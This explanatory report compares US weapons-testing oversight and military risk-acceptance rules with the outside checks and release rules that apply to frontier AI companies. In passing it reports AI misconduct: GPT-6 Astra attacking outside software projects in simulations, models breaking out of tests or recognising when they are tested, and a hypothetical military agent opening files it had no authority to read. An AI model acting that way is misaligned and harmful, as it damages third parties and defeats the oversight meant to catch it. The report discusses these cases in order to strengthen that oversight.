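By July 31, 2026, all the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation.

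The Pentagon said it withheld its weapons test reports because enemies could use AI to identify American weaknesses by combining unclassified details, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, which relays the American outlet Responsible Statecraft. The worry has some basis, since AI is good at this kind of work. But the reports went back 25 years, so enemies have had plenty of time to copy them, and critics said that some direct links still worked.

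The law requires the director to send Congress a version that is unclassified and free of other restrictions, but it doesn't require anyone to put that version online. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to see the reports. They are probably right, but a future AI law would be safer if it explicitly required publication.

Congress tried to protect the office after the cuts. In December 2025 it required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, but the office had not delivered the report by May 2026. According to Lebanon24, the administration proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds. A legal duty to fund a test office is evidently hard to enforce when the official who must request the money wants a smaller office.

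### "The services test for themselves"

The Pentagon's argument that the office repeats the services' own work has some support. Kirby confirms that every service runs operational tests, and found former officials who saw promise in the reorganisation because many layers of testing already exist. Heidi Shyu, a former head of Pentagon research, wanted the office to help with the work as well as assess it.

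The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, mostly checks tests instead of running them, so the argument against repeating tests mostly doesn't apply to it. The services' own testers are separate from the team that manages a weapon, but they belong to the service that wants it. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force's test centre may not "have the clout" to get a fault fixed. He called DOT&E "the hammer" because it reports to Congress.

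The defence also depends on the services keeping their testers. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth how his plans took account of cuts to the services' own test staff. If the services are cutting too, they cannot take over the work the central office gives up.

Safety staff at an AI company are in much the same position as a military service's testers. They may be expert and honest, but they work for the organisation that wants to release the product, and its leaders see their reports first.

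### Who checks the companies

METR tests models by agreement with their developers and has no right to enter a company or see its data. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. DOT&E's report, by contrast, must reach Congress exactly as the Secretary received it.

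The UK's AI Security Institute has public money and access to classified expertise, but it is not a regulator, and no British law requires companies to let it test their models. Its tests of Astra were some of the most informative so far, but OpenAI decided what the institute could see.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on companies' consent. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the presidential order behind the voluntary 30-day review expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or advance clearance.

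The centre may not be doing much testing in public. A director hired in April lost the job within days and the next resigned after a few months, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news aggregator's account that uses a newer name for the centre. It adds that the centre has stopped publishing its regular assessments and that its staff now report informally to the White House. If that is right, the centre has problems similar to DOT&E's, without a law that would at least make them easier to see.

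Third-party evaluators who work inside a company all year could watch a model during training and internal use, when the July attack took place, instead of arriving a few days before a launch. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But the evaluators' access depends on these promises, and a company can end or narrow that access if the evaluators find something embarrassing.

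State law can require outside checks, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that part. An audit law also has to specify who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad result. If the company chooses its own auditor and a bad result has no consequences, the audit adds little to a system card.

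The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European Union, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a recall cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

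This is how the checks compare with DOT&E's powers over a major weapon as of December 2026:

| Check | Legal status | Approves test plans | Access to data | Who gets the findings | Can hold back a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Federal law | Yes | By right | Pentagon leaders and Congress | Until its report arrives |
| METR | Private agreements | No | What the company allows | The company, usually the public | No |
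| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, voluntary access | No | What the company allows | The company and government, partly the public | No |
| CAISI | Government body, voluntary access | No | What the company allows | The company and government | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | No | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | No |
| Evaluators disclosed under SB 53 | State law on disclosure, no required audit | No | What the company allows | The company, which publishes their role | No |
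| European Commission | EU law | No | By right | The Commission | Only after release |

Most of the bodies skilled at testing frontier models have no power, and the Commission, which has real power, gained it only in August. To make good use of its right to evaluate a model, the Commission would also have to hire or borrow testers as good as METR's.

Federal law could change this. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described the main frontier-safety bills as proposals. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

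### Four levels of assurance

The value of an outside check depends largely on what the checker can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing such checks. Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period with limited inside information, roughly like the better outside tests that companies already allow. Access and confidence increase at each level. Level 4 is continuous checking that would work even against a company that tried to deceive its auditor, and it could support an international treaty. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

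An auditor's level of access affects how well it can check whether a company's models have ever broken out of a test. At level 1, the auditor could try to get a nearly finished model to break out. With deeper access, the auditor could read the logs of earlier training runs, interview the engineers and see which alarms they had ignored. But a dishonest company could delete a log. To rule that out, the auditor would need records that the company could not alter, such as an independent count of how much computing each run used, and would have to check that the logs accounted for all of it.

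Apollo's three days of access to Astra probably count as level 1, even though OpenAI let Apollo read some of the model's reasoning. An embedded evaluator could reach a higher level, but working on site would not be enough. The evaluator would also need the right to see logs on request and to report refusals to someone outside the company.

Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an auditor who can copy a model's weights is another person a spy could steal them from. Having auditors examine the model in a secure room at the company, without taking anything away, would reduce that risk. DOT&E's staff handle secret weapon data in a similar way, though they cannot always get a secure room.

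### What would carry over

A Senate-confirmed director would suit a government office that tests AI. A president could still dismiss the director but would have to give Congress a reason. HeadTopics's report on the departures at CAISI doesn't mention any such explanation. Confirming the director does little to protect the rest of the staff, as the cuts at DOT&E showed.

An AI test office should adopt the rule against using advisers who helped build the product, though this would be a greater handicap in AI, where many of the best testers have worked for a frontier company. The payment rule would also carry over well. Developers would pay for the tests, as weapon programmes do, but the office would choose the testers.

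An independent test office for AI companies would need much more money than CAISI has. CAISI's annual budget is $10 million, according to HeadTopics, while DOT&E had about $350 million in the 2025 fiscal year. A single hacking test built around 20 unpublished software flaws would use 10 to 20% of CAISI's budget before the first run.

A fee fixed in law would also give an AI test office an income that no single official could cut. DOT&E's funding depends on the Secretary whose weapons it judges. Defense News reported that the office may have drawn scrutiny by deciding to oversee Golden Dome, Trump's missile shield, though Hegseth told the Senate that his concerns were not specific to that programme. Whatever his motive, a test office should not have to fear losing staff because of what it tests.

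**Test plan approval** would need to change. Testers of frontier models often invent a test after they see something odd, so a plan approved two months earlier would hinder them. But if nobody can object to the plan, a company can leave out the hardest tests, as OpenAI reportedly did when it stopped testing specially trained versions of its newer models for misuse. The office could instead approve a list of questions that the company must answer and leave the methods open.

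The right to see data would carry over best, and most of the other checks depend on it. It has to cover internal use as well as the finished product. DOT&E went two months without data. To avoid the same gap, the office should hold its own copies of test results, or at least have a data connection that does not end when someone else's contract does.

A requirement to send legislators the tester's unedited report would also work for AI. Companies would object that criminals might learn from a full report how to use a model in an attack. The Pentagon's old practice deals with most of that problem by providing a classified report for those who need the details and a public one for everyone else.

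### Holding back a release

The rule that full-rate production must wait for the test report is the hardest part to transfer. A weapon factory can make a few dozen missiles while it waits, but a company that has released a model can serve a million more customers almost at once. The nearest equivalent to a small first production run is giving a limited group of customers access, but testing at that stage comes too late for a model that might do damage during internal use.

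The closest proposal in Congress is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. Under the bill, the National Security Agency would examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that a company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. That would give the agency more power than DOT&E has, since no one is required to fix a weapon after a bad DOT&E report.

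But under the bill, a company may release its model if the government misses its deadline, whereas a major weapon has to wait if DOT&E's report on it is late.

Suppose companies submit 100 new or substantially modified models a year, and each takes one team 30 days to examine. A team can examine 12 a year, so the government would need nine teams. With only three, it could examine 36 models. Under the bill, the other 64 would go on sale without a finished review, while under the weapons rule they would have to wait, and the backlog would grow every year.

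Under the bill, therefore, a government that wants faster releases can get them by cutting the office's staff. Under the weapons rule, the same cuts would delay releases, so companies would press for a larger office or for a way around it, like the middle tier. The weapons rule is safer where a model could do irreversible harm. For other models, a missed deadline could allow a limited release while the review continues.

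Gottheimer also said that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. That is probably true of tests that use secret knowledge about weapons, but less true of tests for deception, where organisations like Apollo have more experience than most governments. An office could hire such organisations, as DOT&E hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, and still make the decision itself.

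### Testing military models that keep changing

The evaluators of frontier models have had to learn how to test a product that changes every few months, a skill the armed forces also need. Nickolas Guertin, who led DOT&E from 2021 to 2023, told Kirby that military testers had to start thinking about weapons that change over time as a matter of course.

The easiest method to transfer would be a large set of hidden, automated tests that testers repeat on each new version. Suppose a model that sorts intelligence reports makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, and an update doubles that rate. With 300 test cases, testers would expect three mistakes before the update and six after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 3,000 cases, they would expect 30 and then 60, and could be fairly sure that the update had made the model worse. Running those cases might take a computer an afternoon.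 Testers could then reserve the slow trials with real crews for updates that changed the results.

Testers would have to replace some of the hidden test cases regularly and look at more than the final answer. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, notes in HeadTopics that older methods only checked whether an agent had completed a task, such as booking a flight, which misses anything it did wrong along the way. A military agent might find the right supply depot after reading files it had no authority to open. Military testers would therefore need the model's logs and should ask for them in the contract.

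Some of the evaluators' other methods would be useful, such as planting bait in a simulated network and reading the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. None of them shows whether a tired crew can use the system under fire. Douglas Schmidt, who ran DOT&E until January 2025, warned that making simulations realistic probably costs more than the staff they are meant to replace. He was talking about weapons in general, and the problem is smaller for a language model because testers can run the actual model and only have to simulate the mission.

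The law now allows this, because the December 2025 exemption replaces one large trial with continuous data collection, but the department has been slower to change. GAO had found that policies for major weapons and the middle tier largely failed to bring in testers early. In an audit published that month, it made 13 recommendations on test policy, and the department fully accepted seven. By August 2026 the department had not acted on any of the 13, according to Senator Warren's office.

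The House's defence bill for 2027 would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents across the department, along with a framework for deploying models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill on July 22, before the Senate had begun to debate its own version. With such a programme, the department could learn from a failure by turning one unit's incident report into a test case for the model's next version within days, provided that DOT&E or a service still has staff free to write it.

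## Who may accept the risk of releasing a system with known faults

An independent test office can find and report a fault, but someone else has to decide whether to release the system anyway. Safety engineers call this decision risk acceptance. Weapons and AI models nearly always have some known faults at release, because fixing every one would take years. The American armed forces have a detailed procedure for accepting risk, while the AI companies wrote their first rules for it in 2023.

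### How a higher risk reaches a more senior official

The military procedure comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, issued in 2012. Engineers list a system's hazards, meaning conditions that could cause an accident. For each hazard, they judge how bad the accident could be and how likely it is during the system's life.

An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. The two judgements together give a risk level. The percentages here are the standard's suggested values.

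| Chance during the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable (1% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers then try to lower the risk, first by designing the hazard out. If they can't, they change the design to reduce it, add protective devices or add warnings, in that order of preference. Procedures and training come last because they depend on people remembering them.

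Someone must accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. A programme manager may accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who supervises several programmes, and a high risk goes to the head of acquisition for the whole service. A representative of the system's users takes part throughout and must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

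Suppose a truck's doors can jam when it rolls into water, and engineers expect someone to drown this way in one truck out of 500. A catastrophic accident with that probability is rated a high risk. If an escape hatch cuts the chance to one in 5,000, the rating falls to serious, and an official one level lower can accept the risk. The programme records the hazard, the evidence and the decision in a tracking system. If accidents in service later show that the risk is greater than the engineers thought, someone has to accept it again at the new level.

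### When software testing is unfinished

Engineers can rarely estimate how often a new program will fail, so under the standard they assess software by how much control it has, not by its probability of failure. A program that can cause an accident before anyone can intervene is in the top category, while one that only supplies information for a human decision is much lower. A program needs more analysis and testing the more control it has and the worse the accident it could cause.

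If a piece of software in the most demanding class has not had all the required work, the programme must record its contribution to the system's risk as high. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or ask for a high-risk acceptance. A manager who is behind schedule therefore needs a more senior official's approval to skip tests. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Hegseth's January 2026 memo has a rule like this.

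### Weapons that choose their own targets

Directive 3000.09 adds another review for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Under the January 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that testing has been realistic. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

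The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review. One identifiable official is therefore responsible for the waiver and must have a reason specific to the case.

The directive leaves out much of the military AI in current use. It excludes cyber capabilities, and its definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover Maven, because people approve the targets Maven recommends. Claude could therefore help rank 1,000 targets in a day without the senior review that a drone choosing a single target by itself would normally need.

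Hegseth did not mention the directive in his January 2026 memo, but he told the Chief Digital and AI Office to make all existing AI policy guidance fit the memo, which could lead to changes in the directive. A December 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of amending the directive.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Under the Department of War's memo, the under secretary for research and engineering sets up a board that meets monthly and has the power to "waive non-statutory requirements and escalate blockers for immediate resolution". The board cannot waive the initial operational test of a major weapon, because federal law requires it. MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are the department's own rules, so the memo, read literally, lets the board waive both.

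That would give a board set up by an under secretary a power the directive reserves for his superior, the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth did not say which rule takes precedence. He also told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". If they follow this literally, they may treat every need as urgent, and the waiver for urgent need would become routine.

Waiving a test can leave less of a record than accepting a known risk. If a commander accepts the risk that a targeting program confuses buses with missile launchers, the fault and the commander's name are on record, but if the board waives the test that would have found the fault, there is no known fault to record. Hegseth did not require the board to give reasons, consult users or set an end date for its waivers, though the board may do all of these in practice.

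### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders judge first. Staff send the group a report on what the model can do. If the model reaches a dangerous level of capability, they add a second report on the planned safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, in practice the chief executive or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions.

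The advisory group therefore cannot stop a release. Under the framework, it must also recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless delays, but it reminds the people judging safety that their employer wants to move quickly.

OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold for harm than the military standard does. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the military standard, an accident is catastrophic if it kills at least one person or causes at least $10 million in damage. A service's head of acquisition would have to decide whether to accept a fault that could kill 500 people, unless those deaths were very unlikely, but the same fault would fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures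 deal with lesser harms.

OpenAI has changed both how much risk it accepts in a release and who decides. In October 2023 it described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve either company's release of a model above a certain capability, beginning with GPT-4. Microsoft had its own commercial interest in a release, but a second organisation at least had to agree. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) describes the first version of the framework, under which the chief executive decided and OpenAI's own board could overrule him. OpenAI could release only models whose remaining risk it scored as "medium" or below.

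The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" scores, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. OpenAI can now release a highly capable model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company still judges what is sufficient, but it no longer has to give the remaining risk a score that outsiders could compare with a limit.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the highest level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to rewrite the framework before any model reached that level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it was preparing a new version in August 2026. Only weeks later, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level. In its November account of staged reviews, OpenAI wrote that its determinations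 "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording may only mean that small decisions don't need the whole group, but it is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group assesses the safeguards for each model that reaches a dangerous level.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules that let them relax their safety requirements when a competitor does not take similar precautions. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must stay "more protective" than the other developer's.

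OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a rival's release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can already get detailed help with a cyberattack from another company's model, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents few attacks. Fortune (2025) read the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one. The text is narrower than that, since it changes the safeguards OpenAI requires but doesn't by itself permit a release. But weaker requirements are easier to meet, so the practical effect may be much the same.

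The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival keeps safeguards from falling toward zero only if the rival stops lowering its standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could cut its own to 70% and remain more protective. If the rival then fell to 40%, OpenAI could go to 50%. The condition that overall risk must not rise protects better, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

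Sam Altman has since taken a firmer line. In September 2026 he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also said that the older frameworks had focused on finished models and that the industry now needed rules for development. A rewritten framework could apply his statement by dropping the competitor clause.

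Anthropic's February 2026 exception concerns whether to pause at all. It applies once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

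Anthropic's exception is also easier to use than OpenAI's because it depends on the size of the company's lead. That size depends partly on unreleased models that outsiders can't see, so a company that wants to go ahead can find some reason to think its lead has shrunk. OpenAI's exception depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can check.

Anthropic had revised an inconvenient promise before. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth safety level before it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had not published everything it had promised about the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. It is reasonable for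 a company to revise a policy as it learns more, but a promise that the company can rewrite just before it takes effect gives the public little protection.

### The rules side by side

This table compares what the written rules require. People may do more than this in practice.

| | MIL-STD-882E | Barrier Removal Board | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | The holder of a specific post | A board | The company's leadership |
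| A written record | Hazard, evidence and decision | Not required by the memo | Reports, decision and reasoning |
| Seniority that rises with risk | Yes | No | No, every recommendation goes to the top |
| A voice for those exposed | Users must agree to serious and high risks | None | None required, though experts may advise |
| An expiry date | None, but new evidence reopens the decision | None | None, but new evidence reopens the decision |

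OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It also sends every recommendation to its leaders, so no junior manager can approve a dangerous model alone. But those leaders have the most to gain from an early release. The military's sign-off isn't independent either, because the head of acquisition for an armed service wants weapons delivered. The military's advantage is that the users' representative must also agree, and that person has no sales target or production schedule to meet.

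Anthropic's policy of 2024 and 2025 came closer to naming individuals, giving the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both worked for the company, and nobody represented the people a faulty model might harm.

None of these rules sets an expiry date for the acceptance of a risk, although the Pentagon's security approvals for software have traditionally lasted no more than three years. For an AI model, a limit of a few months would make more sense, since customers keep finding new uses for it and attackers keep finding new ways to exploit it.

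### GPT-6 Astra under the military procedure

Astra is a good test of these rules because OpenAI released it in September 2026 knowing that it had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations. A military safety engineer would first record this fault as a hazard: a customer gives Astra a difficult security task without saying whether it may use the internet, and Astra attacks an outside software project to complete the task.

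The engineer would next judge how bad the result could be. The hazard is catastrophic because malicious code in a widely used program could easily cost its victims $10 million, and it could kill someone if it shut down a hospital's computers.

The probability is much harder to judge. Astra attacked in 12% of OpenAI's runs when the instructions were unclear, but the test was designed to provoke attacks, and ordinary work rarely creates the same conditions. If only one real task in a billion ended in such an attack and customers gave Astra a million tasks a day for a year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 31%, which would make the risk high.

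If the engineer instead counts each customer's copy of Astra as a separate system, the same hazard becomes a medium risk that a programme manager could accept. With a million customers, each copy does 365 tasks in the year, and the chance that any particular copy carries out an attack is less than one in two million. The military standard allows for both individual items and whole fleets, which works well enough for trucks, but the fleet is the right unit for a model that runs in a million places and can fail the same way in all of them.

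The software method avoids this problem. Astra is an agent that can act before a person has time to intervene, and it could cause a catastrophic accident, so it belongs in the most demanding class. Engineers would then have to analyse its design and code in detail, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network. Because that work would be incomplete, the risk would count as high no matter how few attacks the testers saw.

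The programme would first look for ways to reduce the risk. In OpenAI's tests, the attacks nearly stopped when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. But telling customers to write clearer instructions is a procedure, the weakest kind of remedy under the military standard. Blocking internet access by default would be much stronger, because it would work even when the customer forgot to rule it out. OpenAI's extra monitoring is a protective device, which ranks between the two.

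If Astra were an Army system, the Army's head of acquisition would have to sign to accept the risk, and the users' representative would have to agree first. OpenAI has no exact equivalent to the head of acquisition, and the closest is Altman or someone he chose. For a weapon, the users' representative speaks for the troops, who are often the first to suffer if it fails. Astra's users are its customers, but the victims of a supply-chain attack would mostly be other people who had installed compromised software. A company copying the military rule would also need someone to represent those people, perhaps an official from the government's cybersecurity agency or a maintainer of widely used open-source software.

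The record would cover the exact version of Astra, the tools it could use, the hazard, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. OpenAI's system card already described the attacks and the added monitoring. A military record would also show who accepted the risk and whether the users' representative agreed. If the company had added an expiry date, say 90 days out, Altman would have had to review the decision in early December. By then, the AI Security Institute had new results on Astra's hacking ability.

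This procedure would not necessarily have delayed Astra. The head of acquisition might have decided that Astra's benefits to defenders justified the risk, as OpenAI evidently did. But someone would have had to accept a risk explicitly labeled "high", after hearing from a person with no stake in the release date.

### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period doesn't depend on anyone's courage or judgement at the time. Anthropic adopted one in November 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to improve future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei also wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

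This kind of wait applies to internal use, which release rules don't cover. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for checks at this stage, adding that thieves might steal even a model that nobody is using. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding back only the public release may make things worse. If a company keeps its best model from customers for four months but uses it to build the next one, outsiders fall further behind what the company has, and they learn about the dangers later.

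A wait also changes the incentive to cut tests short. Let *w* be the length of the wait in days, and *T* the time that testers need before researchers may use the model. Testing then delays the research by

max(0, *T* − *w*) days

If the wait is 14 days and the tests take ten, testing delays nothing, and a manager gains nothing by finishing in five. In the break-even rule, *C* for that use of the model falls to zero until the wait ends, so any test with a real chance of finding something is worth running. After day 14, *C* returns to its full value.

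The length of the wait therefore matters. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. That is four weeks, twice Anthropic's wait. A company that tested for that long would still lose two weeks of research and would be tempted to stop early, whereas with a 60-day wait it would lose nothing. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline adds pressure to stop early, because each extra day of testing brings officials closer to missing it.

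Competitive pressure has probably already affected how long Anthropic waits before letting a new model start on its successor. Amodei chose 14 days for his own company but recommended at least 60 for everyone, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* linked the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that even a short wait stops a new model from starting that work at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

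Waiting periods also require more judgement than they seem to, because someone has to decide when training ended, which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Teaching a model to write more reliable code might count as safety work, but it would also make the model better at AI research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts, and that Amodei did not say anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model was used for. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing records could check the waiting period and publish the log.

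During the first weeks, a legal wait protects against pressure better than a required signature does, because no executive can shorten it to meet a launch date. But the wait is equally long for harmless and dangerous models, and it ends on schedule even if tests found a serious danger the day before. Someone must therefore still decide whether to release the model, and sign for that decision, when the wait ends. Lifland would prefer a wait longer than 90 days. He also supports letting the government block models, although he expects disputes over its judgements.

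### When a signature makes a bad risk look approved

The main objection to formal risk acceptance is that it can lead officials to document a fault instead of fixing it. Once a senior official has signed, people lower down may assume that someone has dealt with the problem. The next official sees the earlier approval and signs more easily.

After engineers found serious damage to the rubber seals in a space shuttle booster rocket in 1985, NASA managers imposed a formal constraint on further launches. A manager then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last in 1986, which killed seven astronauts. The commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the history of the seals, even though NASA had a rule, a responsible manager and a record.

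A company or an army accepts the risk whenever it releases a faulty system, whether or not anyone signs for it. Without a signature, it is harder to find out who knew about the faults and what they knew. Patriot's testers had seen the system misclassify targets, yet the Army relied on crews to catch its mistakes without telling them about the problem or testing whether they could. A rule requiring the users' agreement would at least have forced someone to tell the crews. If a signature is required, a cautious official can also refuse to sign, which is easier than stopping a release that never formally needed approval.

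An official's signature is evidence that a system is fit for release only if the official sometimes refuses to sign. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are unfit. If an official approves all 100, one in five approved systems is unfit, the same share as before the review. If the official rejects 15 of the unfit systems and mistakenly rejects five good ones, five of the 80 approved systems are unfit, or one in 16. The Pentagon and the AI companies could publish how many requests their officials refused without revealing any system's weaknesses.

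An expiry date on a waiver helps only if renewal takes some effort. Waivers became routine at NASA because the shuttle kept returning safely, and each safe flight made the next waiver seem more reasonable. If each renewal had required new evidence and a more senior signature, the people deciding whether to launch would probably have learned about the damaged seals.
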